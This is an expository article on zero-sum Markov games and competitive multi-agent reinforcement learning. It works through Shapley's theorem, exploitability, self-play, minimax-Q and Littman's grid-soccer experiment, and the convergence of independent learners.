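# Competitive multi-agent reinforcement learning in zero-sum Markov games: equilibria and learned strategies

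## What a zero-sum Markov game is and what its equilibrium means

A zero-sum Markov game is a model of two opponents who act over a series of steps in an environment that changes in response to both of them, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in *Stochastic Games* (1953), and many economists and biologists still call it a "stochastic game". Competitive multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that builds programs that learn to play such games from experience. Researchers in this field usually judge a learned strategy by its distance from an equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own.

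### Reinforcement learning with one agent

Ordinary reinforcement learning has a single learner, the agent. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment (the position of a vehicle, for instance), picks an action and receives a number, the reward. The environment then moves to a new state at random, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. A policy, also called a strategy, is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Later rewards count for less, with a reward k steps ahead weighted by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The value function of a policy gives the expected sum of discounted rewards from each state when the agent follows that policy. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon because it sets the time scale on which future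 rewards still matter. It is 4 steps at γ = 0.75 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99.

This one-agent problem is a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. With finitely many states and actions, the process always has an optimal policy that never randomises. Value iteration is a standard way to find it. The method starts from any guess at the value of each state, then repeatedly replaces each guess with the highest sum, over the available actions, of the immediate reward and the discounted guess for the next state.

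### Adding an opponent

A two-player zero-sum Markov game is a tuple (S, A, B, P, r, γ). S is a finite set of states, and A and B are the finite action sets of the first and second players. P(s′ | s, a, b) is the probability that the next state is s′ when the players choose a and b in state s. The first player receives r(s, a, b), the second receives −r(s, a, b), and γ is the discount factor. V(x, y) is the expected discounted reward to the first player when the first plays strategy x and the second plays y. Because the two rewards cancel, V describes the outcome for both players, and the first tries to maximize it while the second tries to minimize it.

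In Shapley's model, every step carried some chance of ending the game, whatever the players did, and there was no discount factor. Attia and Oliu-Barton (2019), in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, point out that a discount factor can be interpreted the same way. A discount factor of 0.75 gives future payoffs the same weight as a 25% chance that the game ends after each round.

A small game is enough to work through the theory by hand. A runner wants to get past a guard. In each round, the runner picks Dash or Wait and, at the same time, the guard picks Block or Watch. The game ends unless they pick Wait and Watch, in which case nothing happens and the round repeats, with future payoffs discounted by a factor of 0.75.

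| | Guard: Block | Guard: Watch |
|---|---|---|
| **Runner: Dash** | runner gets 0, game ends | runner gets 1, game ends |
| **Runner: Wait** | runner gets 1, game ends | runner gets 0, round repeats |

A runner who always dashes loses to a guard who always blocks, and a runner who always waits loses to a guard who always watches, since the runner then never collects anything. The runner therefore has to use a mixed strategy, which chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities.

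The need to randomise arises because both players choose at once. *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* calls such games "concurrent" and calls games "turn-based" if only one player chooses in each state. The tuple also covers turn-based games such as chess, where the player who is not moving has only one available action. Neither player gains by mixing in turn-based games. In the runner's game, if the guard had to announce a choice first, the runner would collect 1 every time by waiting out a block or dashing past a watcher. If the runner had to announce first, the guard could hold the runner to 0.

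The definition also assumes that both players see the whole state. The only thing hidden from a player is the opponent's choice in the current step. Poker and Stratego, a board game with concealed pieces, break this assumption. A player with imperfect information does not know which state the game is in, and so cannot use a rule that maps states to actions. The strategy must instead use the history of observations, and the value of a position depends on what each player has revealed so far. Shapley's method, which assigns a value to each state separately, therefore does not carry over directly.

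### Best response and Nash equilibrium

When the second player's strategy y is fixed, the first player can treat the opponent as part of the environment. Averaging the rewards and transition probabilities over the second player's actions under y gives an ordinary Markov decision process, as Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues (2025) note in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*. A best response to y is an optimal policy of that process, so there is always a best response that does not randomise, even in games where players must randomise in equilibrium.

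A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies (x, y) in which each is a best response to the other. Zhang (2026), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, states the condition as a double inequality that must hold from every starting state, for all alternative strategies x′ and y′:

V(x′, y) ≤ V(x, y) ≤ V(x, y′)

On the left, the first player cannot raise the payoff by switching. On the right, the second player cannot lower it.

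### Shapley's theorem and why it holds

Shapley proved that every game of this kind has a value and that both players have optimal strategies that are stationary, which means they depend only on the current state and not on the time or earlier moves. The value is the highest expected total reward that the first player can guarantee, and also the lowest to which the second player can limit the first. Farina (2024), in *Markov (aka stochastic) games*, expresses this as an equality between the maximum over the first player's strategies of the minimum over the second's, and the minimum over the second player's strategies of the maximum over the first's.

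The proof starts from matrix games, which have a single round and a table of payoffs with one row for each action of the first player and one column for each action of the second. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every matrix game M has a value, val(M), such that the first player can randomize over rows to get at least val(M) on average against any column, and the second can randomize over columns to hold the first to at most val(M) on average against any row.

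Now suppose the players had a list W giving the worth of every state. The decision in state s would then be a matrix game as well. Its cell for actions a and b would hold the immediate reward plus the discounted worth of whatever comes next:

M_s(W)[a, b] = r(s, a, b) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) · W(s′), summing over next states s′

The Shapley operator takes the list W and replaces each entry W(s) with val(M_s(W)). It works like single-agent value iteration, except that it takes the value of a matrix game instead of the maximum over actions. If W already holds the true values of the game, the operator does not change it, so finding those values means finding a fixed point of the operator.

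In the runner's game only one state matters, so W is a single number. The matrix has 0 and 1 in the Dash row, and 1 and 0.75·W in the Wait row. As long as 0.75·W is at most 1, its value is 1/(2 − 0.75·W), and the runner's optimal probability of dashing is one minus that value. Starting from W = 0, the operator gives the following sequence.

| Pass | Value of the game | Runner's chance of dashing | Distance from 2/3 |
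|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.615 | 0.385 | 0.051 |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | 0.017 |
| 4 | 0.661 | 0.339 | 0.006 |
| 5 | 0.665 | 0.335 | 0.002 |
| limit | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 |

At equilibrium, the runner dashes one time in three, the guard blocks one time in three, and the game is worth 2/3 to the runner. Renault (2019), in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, treats the same game in abstract form and gives its value as 1/(1 + √(1 − γ)) for any discount factor γ, which is 2/3 at γ = 0.75.

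In the intermediate rows, the number after pass k is the value of a game that stops after k rounds. The runner should dash half the time with one round left, but a little less than 40% of the time with two rounds left, because waiting can then lead to another round. So in a game of fixed length, the best strategy depends on how many rounds remain. Farina solves such games by backward induction, computing an equilibrium for the last step and then working back to the start.

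Applying the operator repeatedly leads from any starting guess to the same fixed point, because the operator is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the distance between any two guesses by a fixed factor. Suppose the entries of two guesses W and W′ differ by at most d. A guess enters each cell of the matrix only as an average over next states multiplied by γ, so corresponding cells differ by at most γd. The values of the two matrices then also differ by at most γd, since a mix of rows that guarantees some amount in one matrix guarantees at least that amount less γd in the other. One application of the operator therefore brings the guesses within γd of each other. There cannot be two different fixed points, because the operator would have to bring them closer together while leaving both unchanged.

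By this argument, the error falls by at least a quarter on each pass when γ = 0.75. In the table it falls by about two thirds, because the future enters the runner's game only when the runner waits and the guard watches. At equilibrium this happens in 4/9 of rounds, so each pass leaves about 0.75 × 4/9 = 1/3 of the error. The worst-case bound weakens as γ approaches 1, and the number of passes needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the effective horizon. In 2019 Attia and Oliu-Barton described computing the value of a finite stochastic game in polynomial time as a famous open problem. In notes from 2024, Farina writes that the zero-sum case is tractable when γ stays well below 1 and an approximate equilibrium is enough.

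The last step of the proof is to get equilibrium strategies from the fixed point v. In each state s, let the first player use an optimal mixed strategy for the matrix game M_s(v). Whatever the opponent does at that step, the expected reward plus γ times the expected v of the next state is at least v(s). The same holds at every later step, so after n steps the expected discounted rewards plus a remainder weighted by γ^n total at least v(s). The remainder vanishes as n grows, which guarantees the first player at least v(s). Kalogiannis (2021), in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, presents this as a small change of rules in which the game stops after t steps and the players receive the value v of the state they would have entered, and then lets t go to infinity. By the same argument with the roles reversed, the second player can hold the first to at most v(s). So v is the value of the game, and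 the two strategies form an equilibrium. Although these strategies are stationary, their guarantees hold even against an opponent who remembers every move.

The theorem depends on discounting. As γ rises towards 1, the value of the runner's game rises and the optimal chance of dashing falls. At γ = 0.99 the value is 0.91 and the runner dashes with probability 1/11 in each round. At γ = 1 the runner has no optimal strategy. A runner who never dashes gets nothing against a guard who only watches, and a runner who has any chance of dashing in some round may be blocked in that round. The runner can therefore guarantee any amount below 1, but not 1. Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman proved in the early 1980s that the value still exists without discounting, as the limit of the discounted values.

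### What an equilibrium guarantees

A zero-sum Markov game can have many equilibria, but they all have the same value. Let (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) be two of them. In the first pair, the first player gains nothing by switching to x₂, so V(x₁, y₁) ≥ V(x₂, y₁). In the second pair, the second player gains nothing by switching to y₁, so V(x₂, y₁) ≥ V(x₂, y₂). Therefore V(x₁, y₁) ≥ V(x₂, y₂), and the same argument with the labels exchanged gives the reverse inequality, so all three quantities are equal. The crossed pair (x₂, y₁) is also an equilibrium, because the first player gets at least the value by playing x₂ against any strategy, and at most the value by playing any strategy against y₁.

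This property makes equilibrium a usable goal for a learner that trains alone. If two programs each learn an equilibrium separately, their strategies still form an equilibrium when paired, even if the two equilibria are different.

This fails with general payoffs, where one side's gain need not be the other's loss. For example, two people who want to meet each get 2 if both go to the station, 1 if both go to the harbour, and nothing if they go to different places. Both meetings are equilibria, but they differ in value, and if each player follows a different equilibrium, both get nothing. Every discounted game with finitely many players, states and actions still has a stationary equilibrium, by a 1964 theorem that Farina proves, but finding one is computationally intractable in general.

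In the zero-sum case, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum expected payoff. A runner who dashes one time in three expects at least 2/3 against any guard, even one who knows these probabilities in advance. But an equilibrium strategy does not adapt to the opponent. In this game it earns exactly 2/3 against every guard, including one who always watches, while a runner who noticed that habit would dash at once and earn 1. An equilibrium strategy earns more than its guarantee only when the opponent makes an outright blunder. Suppose the guard had a third option, Leave, that gave the runner 1 whatever the runner did. No sensible guard would use it, so the equilibrium would stay the same, but the equilibrium runner would earn more than 2/3 against a guard who did leave. Exploiting a weak opponent is a separate ability. Zhang calls a learner "rational" if it approaches a best response whenever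 the opponent's strategy settles down, and proves this separately from convergence to equilibrium.

The floor also depends on good play in states that equilibrium play never reaches. Freihaut and colleagues show this with a game of three states. In the first state, the second player alone chooses whether the game moves to a state where nothing happens or to one where the two play a matching game that favours the first player. A sensible second player always avoids the matching game, so a learner who trains only on recordings of equilibrium play never sees it and does not learn how to play it. An opponent can then steer the game there on purpose, which would be foolish against an equilibrium player, and profit from the learner's ignorance. They prove that in games like this no method that learns from a fixed set of recordings can succeed, and that the shortfall grows in proportion to the length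 of the game.

### Exploitability and the duality gap

Learned strategies are almost never exact equilibria, so researchers need to measure how far off they are. A strategy's exploitability is the game's value minus the strategy's expected payoff against a best response. If a runner dashes half the time, a guard who always watches concedes 0.8 and a guard who always blocks concedes 0.5. Blocking is the best response, and the game's value is 2/3, so the exploitability of the runner's strategy is 2/3 − 1/2, or 1/6.

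The same runner earns the full 2/3 against an equilibrium guard. That guard blocks just often enough to make Dash and Wait equally good, so how often the runner chooses each one doesn't affect its average payoff. A test against an excellent opponent can therefore miss a flaw, and finding it takes an opponent that exploits this particular strategy.

The duality gap applies the idea to a pair of strategies. It is the sum of what the two players could each gain by switching to a best response, and it is zero exactly at equilibrium. If the runner and the guard both mix half and half, the runner's expected payoff is 0.615. The runner could raise that to 0.8 by always waiting, a gain of 0.185, and the guard could lower it to 0.5 by always blocking, a gain of 0.115, so the duality gap is 0.3. It also equals the sum of the two exploitabilities, 1/6 for the runner and 2/15 for the guard, because the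 value of the game cancels out.

Papers measure distance from equilibrium in different ways. Zhang takes the largest gap over all starting states, while Freihaut and colleagues average the gap over a distribution of starting states and call it the "Nash gap". Chen and colleagues count only the larger of the two players' gains instead of the sum, so their gap can be as little as half as large for the same pair of strategies.

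Small local errors can add up to a large duality gap. Zhang bounds the duality gap of the whole game by 2/(1 − γ)² times the sum of two errors. The first is the largest duality gap in any of the one-step matrix games, and the second is the largest change that applying the Shapley operator once would make to the estimated values. Both are measured with rewards multiplied by 1 − γ. The multiplier in the bound is 32 at γ = 0.75 and 20,000 at γ = 0.99. This is a worst case, but it gives some idea of why long games are harder to solve accurately than short ones.

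In a large game, nobody can compute an exact best response, so researchers fix the strategy they want to test and train a new opponent against it, which is an ordinary single-agent problem. The amount this opponent wins beyond the game's value is a lower bound on the strategy's exploitability, since a better-trained opponent might win more. An opponent that wins more than the value therefore shows that the strategy is exploitable, but failing to train one is only weak evidence that it isn't.

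### Self-play

The usual way to train a strategy for a two-player game without human opponents is self-play, in which an agent plays against itself or an earlier copy of itself. In a game with distinct roles, such as runner and guard, the agent learns both. Self-play provides an opponent that is always available and about as strong as the learner. If training reaches a pair of strategies that neither side can improve against the other, that pair is by definition a Nash equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, each strategy in the pair then guarantees its side at least its equilibrium expected payoff against any opponent.

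Training may never reach the equilibrium. Suppose the runner and the guard take turns switching to a best response to the other's latest strategy. If the guard always blocks, the runner learns to always wait. The guard then learns to always watch, the runner learns to always dash, and the guard goes back to always blocking, which restarts the cycle. Each change improves the player's result against the current opponent, but the runner's exploitability stays at 2/3, the largest possible in this game. If the runner spends half the cycle on each action, averaging its strategies gives the half-and-half strategy, which has a lower exploitability of 1/6 but is still not the equilibrium.

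The Shapley operator avoids such cycles because it solves for both players at once in every state, and since it is a contraction, each pass gets closer to the solution. Applying it requires knowing the reward function and the transition probabilities. A learning agent starts without either, so it must use the moves and rewards it observes during play to estimate them or to learn without them.

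## Grid soccer: the first learning algorithm for these games

*Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Littman, 1994) introduced minimax-Q, which estimates equilibrium strategies from observed moves and rewards, and tested it on a miniature game of soccer. Littman recalls in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* that the idea came from a video game called "sumo". A good sumo player needs to act somewhat randomly to fake out the opponent, and Q-learning, the standard learning method of the time, could not produce this behaviour.

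### The game

The field is a grid of four rows and five columns. Players A and B stand on different squares, and one of them has the ball. On each turn, both players choose at once to move north, south, east or west or to stand still, and their moves happen in random order. A player who tries to move onto the other's square stays in place, and the ball goes to the other player. A player who carries the ball into the correct goal (on the left for A, on the right for B) scores one point. The players then return to their starting squares, and the ball goes to one of them at random. The discount factor is 0.9. The players' positions and possession of the ball give 20 × 19 × 2 = 760 states. Researchers still use the game as a test, for instance in *Approximate State Abstraction for Markov Games* (2024).

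Because of the rule for losing the ball, a good defender stands where the attacker wants to go. Suppose B is directly between A and the goal. If A always goes south from this position, B can go south too and still be in the way. If A always stands still, B can do the same. A defender who knows the attacker's deterministic strategy can therefore block it forever. If the attacker instead chooses at random between standing still and going south, the defender will eventually be in the wrong row, and the attacker will have a clear path to the goal.

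### From Q-learning to minimax-Q

Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning in 1989 for a single agent. The learner keeps a table whose entry Q(s, a) estimates the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. When the learner takes a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′, it updates one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)), with the maximum over actions a′

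The learning rate α sets how much weight the new observation gets. The learner doesn't need to know the transition probabilities, because next states occur with those probabilities and the updates average over them. In a game, the learner treats the opponent as part of the environment. It ends up with a deterministic strategy, choosing the action with the highest entry in each state.

Minimax-Q adds the opponent's action o to the table and replaces the maximum with the value of a matrix game. One round of learning goes as follows:

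1. In state s, the learner draws an action from its current mixed strategy for that state. One time in five it picks an action uniformly at random instead, to keep exploring.
2. After seeing the opponent's action, the reward and the next state, it updates Q(s, a, o) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a, o) + α · (r + γ · V(s′)), where V(s′) is its current estimate of the value of the next state.
3. It solves a small linear program for state s, which finds the probabilities π(a) and the largest number v such that Σ π(a) · Q(s, a, o) ≥ v for every opponent action o. The probabilities become the new strategy in s, and v becomes V(s).
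4. It multiplies α by a constant slightly below 1.

The runner's game from the previous section illustrates one update. Suppose the table is already correct in the three cells where the game ends, but has 0.4 for Wait against Watch instead of the correct 0.5. The linear program then gives a state value of 0.625 and a dash probability of 0.375. Now the runner waits, the guard watches, and the round repeats with no reward. With α = 0.5, the entry becomes 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.625 = 0.434. Solving the program again raises the state value to 0.639 and lowers the dash probability to 0.361, both closer to their equilibrium values of 2/3 and 1/3.

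Littman acknowledged that solving a linear program at every learning step takes a lot of computation, and suggested that approximate solutions might be enough. Minimax-Q also needs a larger table than Q-learning, with 19,000 entries for soccer instead of 3,800. On an 8 × 8 field, it needs 201,600. *Value Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2013) avoids such tables by estimating values from a limited set of features. Policies trained this way on the 8 × 8 field also played reasonably well on a 40 × 40 field, where they nearly matched a benchmark player built from the same features.

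### The experiment

Littman trained four policies for a million steps each. Two used minimax-Q, one against an opponent that moved at random (MR) and one against another minimax-Q learner (MM). The other two used Q-learning with the same settings, one against a random opponent (QR) and one against another Q-learner (QQ).

After training, Littman froze the policies and tested them against three kinds of opponent. The first moved at random. The second was a hand-built player with simple deterministic rules for scoring and blocking, which won 99.5% of its games against the random player. The third was a "challenger", a new Q-learner trained to beat the frozen policy, as in the exploitability test described earlier. Each test lasted 100,000 steps, and every step had a 10% chance of ending the game in a draw, to imitate the discount factor. The table gives the percentage of games each policy won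 and, in brackets, the number of games that ended in a goal.

| Policy | Against random player | Against hand-built player | Against its own challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR (minimax-Q, trained against random) | 99.3% (6,500) | 48.1% (4,300) | 35.0% (4,300) |
| MM (minimax-Q, trained against minimax-Q) | 99.3% (7,200) | 53.7% (5,300) | 37.5% (4,400) |
| QR (Q-learning, trained against random) | 99.4% (11,300) | 26.1% (14,300) | 0.0% (5,500) |
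| QQ (Q-learning, trained against Q-learning) | 99.5% (8,600) | 76.3% (3,300) | 0.0% (1,200) |

The policies performed similarly against the random player. Against the hand-built player, the two Q-learning policies performed very differently, which Littman attributed to luck. QQ had happened to learn a perfect defence against that player and QR had not, and a slightly different opponent could have reversed the result.

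The game is symmetric, so an equilibrium strategy should win half its decided games even against the best possible challenger. Both minimax-Q policies won less than half, so they had not reached equilibrium after a million steps. The Q-learning policies could not score against their challengers, because they were deterministic and every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence. QQ had the best record against the other two opponents, so testing against a fixed set of opponents did not reveal this weakness.

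The win percentages leave out draws, though, and most of these games were draws. Against its challenger, MR conceded about 1,300 more goals than it scored, MM 1,100 more, QR 5,500 more and QQ 1,200 more. Averaged over all games, including roughly 9,500 draws in each test, the loss per game was about 0.09 points for MR, 0.08 for MM, 0.37 for QR and 0.11 for QQ. These figures are close to the discounted score the learners were trying to maximise, and since the value of the game is zero, they are rough lower bounds on exploitability. By this measure QQ was only slightly worse than the minimax-Q policies. It had no working attack against its challenger, but its defence was hard to get past.

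### The convergence proof

Littman could not prove in 1994 that minimax-Q converges. Littman and Szepesvári proved it in *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model* (1996), which covers a family of learning rules that differ in how they summarise the values of the available actions. Q-learning takes the maximum, and minimax-Q takes the value of a matrix game. The proof requires the summary to be a non-expansion, meaning that if no input changes by more than d, the output does not change by more than d. The value of a matrix game has this property, for the reason given earlier for Shapley's operator.

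The learner is harder to analyze because it updates one entry at a time, from a single random sample, using estimates for other states that may be out of date. An update with learning rate α keeps a share 1 − α of the old entry's error and adds at most γα times the largest error elsewhere in the table. The two weights add up to 1 − α(1 − γ), which is less than 1, so apart from random noise the errors tend to shrink. A learning rate that decays at the right speed averages out the noise. *A Unified Analysis of Value-Function-Based Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Szepesvári and Littman, 1999) is a later journal article that covers the theorem.

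Under the theorem's conditions, the table converges to the correct values with probability 1. The theorem requires that every combination of state, own action and opponent's action come up infinitely often, and that the learning rates for each combination add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. The soccer experiment's schedule does not meet the learning-rate condition, because its rates would add up to only about 217,000 however long training went on, or an average of about 11 per table entry. The theorem also doesn't limit how long convergence can take. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, notes that methods that learn from samples have much slower guaranteed convergence than methods like Shapley's, which work with a known model.

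The condition on the opponent's actions matters in practice because a learner cannot force its opponent to try everything. MM did slightly better than MR in the experiment, although the training opponent should make no difference to minimax-Q with unlimited training. Littman attributed the gap to a strong opponent leading the learner into the important parts of the game. In the retrospective, he accepts the criticism that an uncooperative training opponent may show the learner only a fraction of the states and leave it to play very badly in the rest. He prefers the guarantees of R-Max, a later method that builds an estimated model of the game and assumes the highest possible reward in any state it has rarely visited, which draws the learner to those states.

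### Rational and convergent learners

Because minimax-Q learns an equilibrium strategy, it does not exploit a weak opponent, such as one who almost always plays rock in rock, paper, scissors. Bowling and Veloso (2001), in *Rational and Convergent Learning in Stochastic Games*, made this objection precise with two criteria, rationality and convergence. A learner is rational if it finds a best response to an opponent whose strategy has settled. It is convergent if its own strategy settles, usually on the condition that the other players use a particular kind of learning method, such as the same one. Minimax-Q is convergent but not rational, while Q-learning is rational but not convergent because it cannot settle on a mixed strategy where the equilibrium requires one. If all the players are rational and their strategies settle, the result must be a Nash equilibrium.

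Bowling and Veloso designed their own method, WoLF policy hill-climbing, to satisfy both criteria. WoLF stands for "win or learn fast". The learner keeps an ordinary Q-learning table, which has no column for the opponent's actions, and a mixed strategy. After each step it moves a little probability towards the action with the highest value in the table. The moves are larger when the learner is losing than when it is winning, by a factor of two or four in their experiments. The learner counts as winning if its current strategy has a higher expected value, according to the table, than the average of its past strategies.

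With a single learning speed, two such learners circle the equilibrium in a game like matching pennies. With two speeds, they spiral in toward it. In the two-action case, a player is winning exactly while its strategy is moving away from equilibrium, so it moves away slowly and comes back fast. If the fast speed is twice the slow one, each loop reduces the distance from equilibrium to a quarter of what it was.

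Bowling and Veloso (2002), in *Multiagent learning using a variable learning rate*, proved convergence only for a restricted class of repeated matrix games. They had no proof for games with many states, so the evidence for soccer is experimental. After a million steps of self-play, their learner came about as close to equilibrium as Littman's had, judged by its results against trained challengers, which is a good result for a method that never uses the opponent's moves. It improved with another million steps, while hill-climbing with a fixed learning rate barely improved with up to three million.

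Littman had already pointed out in 1994 that if a learner keeps adapting, a devious opponent can lead it into a poor strategy and then exploit it. A fixed equilibrium strategy avoids this risk. Adapting helps against a weak opponent with stable habits, but it is risky against one who changes habits on purpose.

### Stopping before every state has come up

The convergence theorem assumes that learning never ends, but in a large game it has to stop long before the learner has seen every state. Anderson, Darken and Hespanha (2025), in *Zero-sum turn games using Q-learning*, studied what goes wrong when it does, in turn-based games. Neither player needs to randomise there, so the learner needs no linear program and no column for the opponent's action. The update is

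Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r ± max Q(s′, a′))

where r is the reward to the player who moved. The sign is plus if the same player moves next and minus if the turn passes to the opponent. For games without chance that end after a limited time, Anderson and colleagues proved that with α = 1 and all entries starting at zero, the table becomes exactly right after finitely many updates, provided that every state and action keeps coming up. The entries for the last moves become correct first, then the ones before them, and so on back to the start.

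If learning stops early, an agent with no opponent is still fairly safe. Its strategy may not be the best one, but its table predicts its reward correctly as long as it stays within the states it has explored. In a game, an opponent can steer play out of those states, as with the learner trained only on recordings, and the actual payoff can then be much worse than the table predicts.

Their remedy starts with a list of opponent strategies to guard against, usually rules of thumb from expert players. In training, the learner's current strategy alternates between playing itself and playing each strategy on the list, from both sides. Training may stop only when these games reach no new states and the table no longer changes. Anderson and colleagues proved that the learned strategy then earns at least what its table predicts against every strategy on the list.

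They tested this in Atlatl, a war game on a hexagonal board, using a scenario with about a billion states and 16 expert strategies. Without the remedy, the red side's learned strategy earned less than its table predicted against some of the 16, while blue's happened to earn at least the predicted reward against all of them. With the remedy, training met the stopping condition after about 500,000 games, which would take roughly 20 minutes on a laptop processor at the reported speed. Both sides then earned at least the predicted reward against all 16 strategies, which are the only ones the guarantee covers. The strategies learned with the remedy were more cautious and had lower predicted rewards, though adding more random exploration recovered some of the difference.

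## Two learners who cannot see each other's moves: when play settles at equilibrium

Minimax-Q works only if the learner can see which action the opponent took. In a harder setting, each learner sees only the current state, its own action and its own payoff. Cai, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, call two learners "uncoupled" if they learn from this information alone, without communicating or sharing a source of randomness. The term "bandit feedback" comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, where a gambler finds out what the chosen machine pays but not what the others would have paid.

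The main difficulty is that the opponent is learning too, so an action that works well now may work badly later. Many proofs avoid this difficulty by showing that the average of all the strategies used during training approaches equilibrium. The learners' latest strategies may still be far from that average. Last-iterate convergence is the stronger property that the latest strategies themselves approach equilibrium.

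### Why plain gradient steps fail

Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, show the problem with a very small example. One player picks a number x and wants the product xy to be small, and the other picks y and wants it to be large. The equilibrium is x = 0 and y = 0, since neither player can change the product while the other stays at zero. Suppose each player repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that improves its payoff fastest. With step size η, the updates are

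x ← x − ηy and y ← y + ηx

If both players move at once, the new squared distance from equilibrium is (x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)². The cross terms cancel, leaving (1 + η²)(x² + y²). With η = 0.1, every step multiplies the squared distance by 1.01, so it doubles in about 70 steps and play spirals outward. Smaller steps slow the spiral but cannot reverse it, because 1 + η² is still greater than 1.

If the players take turns instead, they circle the equilibrium at a roughly constant distance, and the average of their positions converges to it. With simultaneous moves, the average diverges too, because x and y are unbounded. In a matrix game, the players choose probabilities, which must stay between 0 and 1, and the average converges even though the strategies keep cycling.

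Averaging may not work in Markov games. The proof for matrix games uses the fact that a player who mixes two actions equally earns the average of their payoffs, which isn't true in the runner's game. Against a guard who always watches, a runner who always dashes collects 1 and a runner who always waits collects 0. A runner who dashes half the time collects 0.8 rather than the average of 0.5, because waiting leaves another chance to dash.

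### Extrapolation, regularization and slow values

A 1976 method called extragradient stops the spiral. Each player takes a trial step, measures the gradient there, then returns to its starting point and takes the real step using that gradient. In the xy game, Gidel and colleagues show that each step multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by 1 − η² + η⁴, which is 0.9901 at η = 0.1. After 100 steps the squared distance is 37% of its starting value, whereas plain steps would have made it 2.7 times as large. Optimistic gradient methods get a similar effect by using the previous step's gradient to predict the next one, so they compute one gradient per step instead of two.

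Both methods depend on accurate gradients. *Explore Aggressively, Update Conservatively* (2020) shows that noise can stop the last iterate of extragradient from converging, even in a game as simple as xy, and that making the trial step larger than the real one restores convergence. Noise is unavoidable with bandit feedback because each learner estimates its gradient from single payoffs.

Regularization changes the game rather than the update rule. In the xy game, suppose we add a penalty to each player's objective equal to 0.05 times the square of that player's number. Plain simultaneous steps of size 0.1 then become x ← 0.99x − 0.1y and y ← 0.99y + 0.1x, and each step multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by 0.9901, the same factor as with extragradient. For mixed strategies, the usual regularizer is entropy, −Σ p·ln p, which rewards a player for spreading probability over its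 actions. Another is the log barrier, a penalty of −Σ ln p that grows without limit as any probability approaches zero.

With bandit feedback, a learner estimates payoffs by dividing the payoff it received by the probability of the action it took, which makes the estimate right on average. An action with probability 0.001 therefore produces an estimate a thousand times larger than the payoff, and a few such estimates can distort the strategy. The log barrier helps by keeping probabilities away from zero.

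Regularization usually changes the game's equilibrium. In the xy game both equilibria are at zero, but in general the learners have to reduce the regularization over time to reach the original equilibrium, which also weakens the pull that stops them from cycling. Regularised Nash Dynamics, the method behind a strong Stratego program, deals with the same trade-off.

Markov games add another source of instability. The payoffs in each state's matrix game include the values of the states that may follow, and those values change whenever the players change their strategies in those later states. Most methods therefore update values more slowly than strategies, so that each matrix game stays nearly fixed while the players learn it.

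### From unequal speeds to identical learners

Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, proved the first bound on how many games independent learners need to play. After each game, each player adjusts its strategy with a gradient estimated from its own actions and rewards, but one learns much more slowly. For a target accuracy ε, the step sizes are proportional to ε^10.5 and ε^6, so at ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the slow player's steps are about 30,000 times smaller.

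The fast player can then come close to a best response to the slow player's current policy. The slow player is in effect training against its own worst opponent, so its gradient steps reduce its exploitability. The proof must also rule out policies that no small change would improve but a large one would. Daskalakis and colleagues show that none exist against a fixed opponent, as long as the starting positions cover the states that matter.

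The guarantee covers only the slower player. A strategy picked at random from that player's training run has low expected exploitability, but the final strategy may not. Getting the same guarantee for the other player takes a second run with the roles reversed. The players also need a small amount of coordination, because they must agree beforehand which of them will learn more slowly.

They left open whether extragradient with equal, constant learning rates always converges, even in one-state games like the runner's. It converged in their experiments, with oscillations in one game. The usual proof does not apply because it requires that the gradient step never point away from the equilibrium, and they found one-state games where it sometimes does.

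In *Last-iterate Convergence of Decentralized Optimistic Gradient Descent/Ascent*, Wei, Lee and colleagues (2021) have both players learn by the same rule at the same speed. In every state, the players take optimistic gradient steps using a slowly changing estimate of the values of later states. At γ = 0.75, the t-th update of this estimate gives the new information a weight of 9/(8 + t), so the matrix game in each state gradually stops changing. Both players' strategies converge to equilibrium.

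When the players learn from observed payoffs, they must keep their strategies fixed for a long batch of moves, estimate their gradients from it, and then update their strategies in every state at the same time. To choose the batch length, they need to know how long the game takes to get from one state to another. Reaching an average duality gap of ε takes a number of moves proportional to ε^−8. The proof also requires very small step sizes, at most about 0.000003 for a game with one state and γ = 0.75.

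Wei and colleagues also explain why a learner like this exploits a weak opponent with a fixed strategy. The learner never sees the opponent's moves, so it cannot distinguish this opponent from one with only one action in a slightly different game, where chance produces the same mixture of rewards and next states. An opponent with one action has nothing to learn, so it follows the algorithm automatically and the convergence theorem applies. The equilibrium strategy in that game is the best response in the real one.

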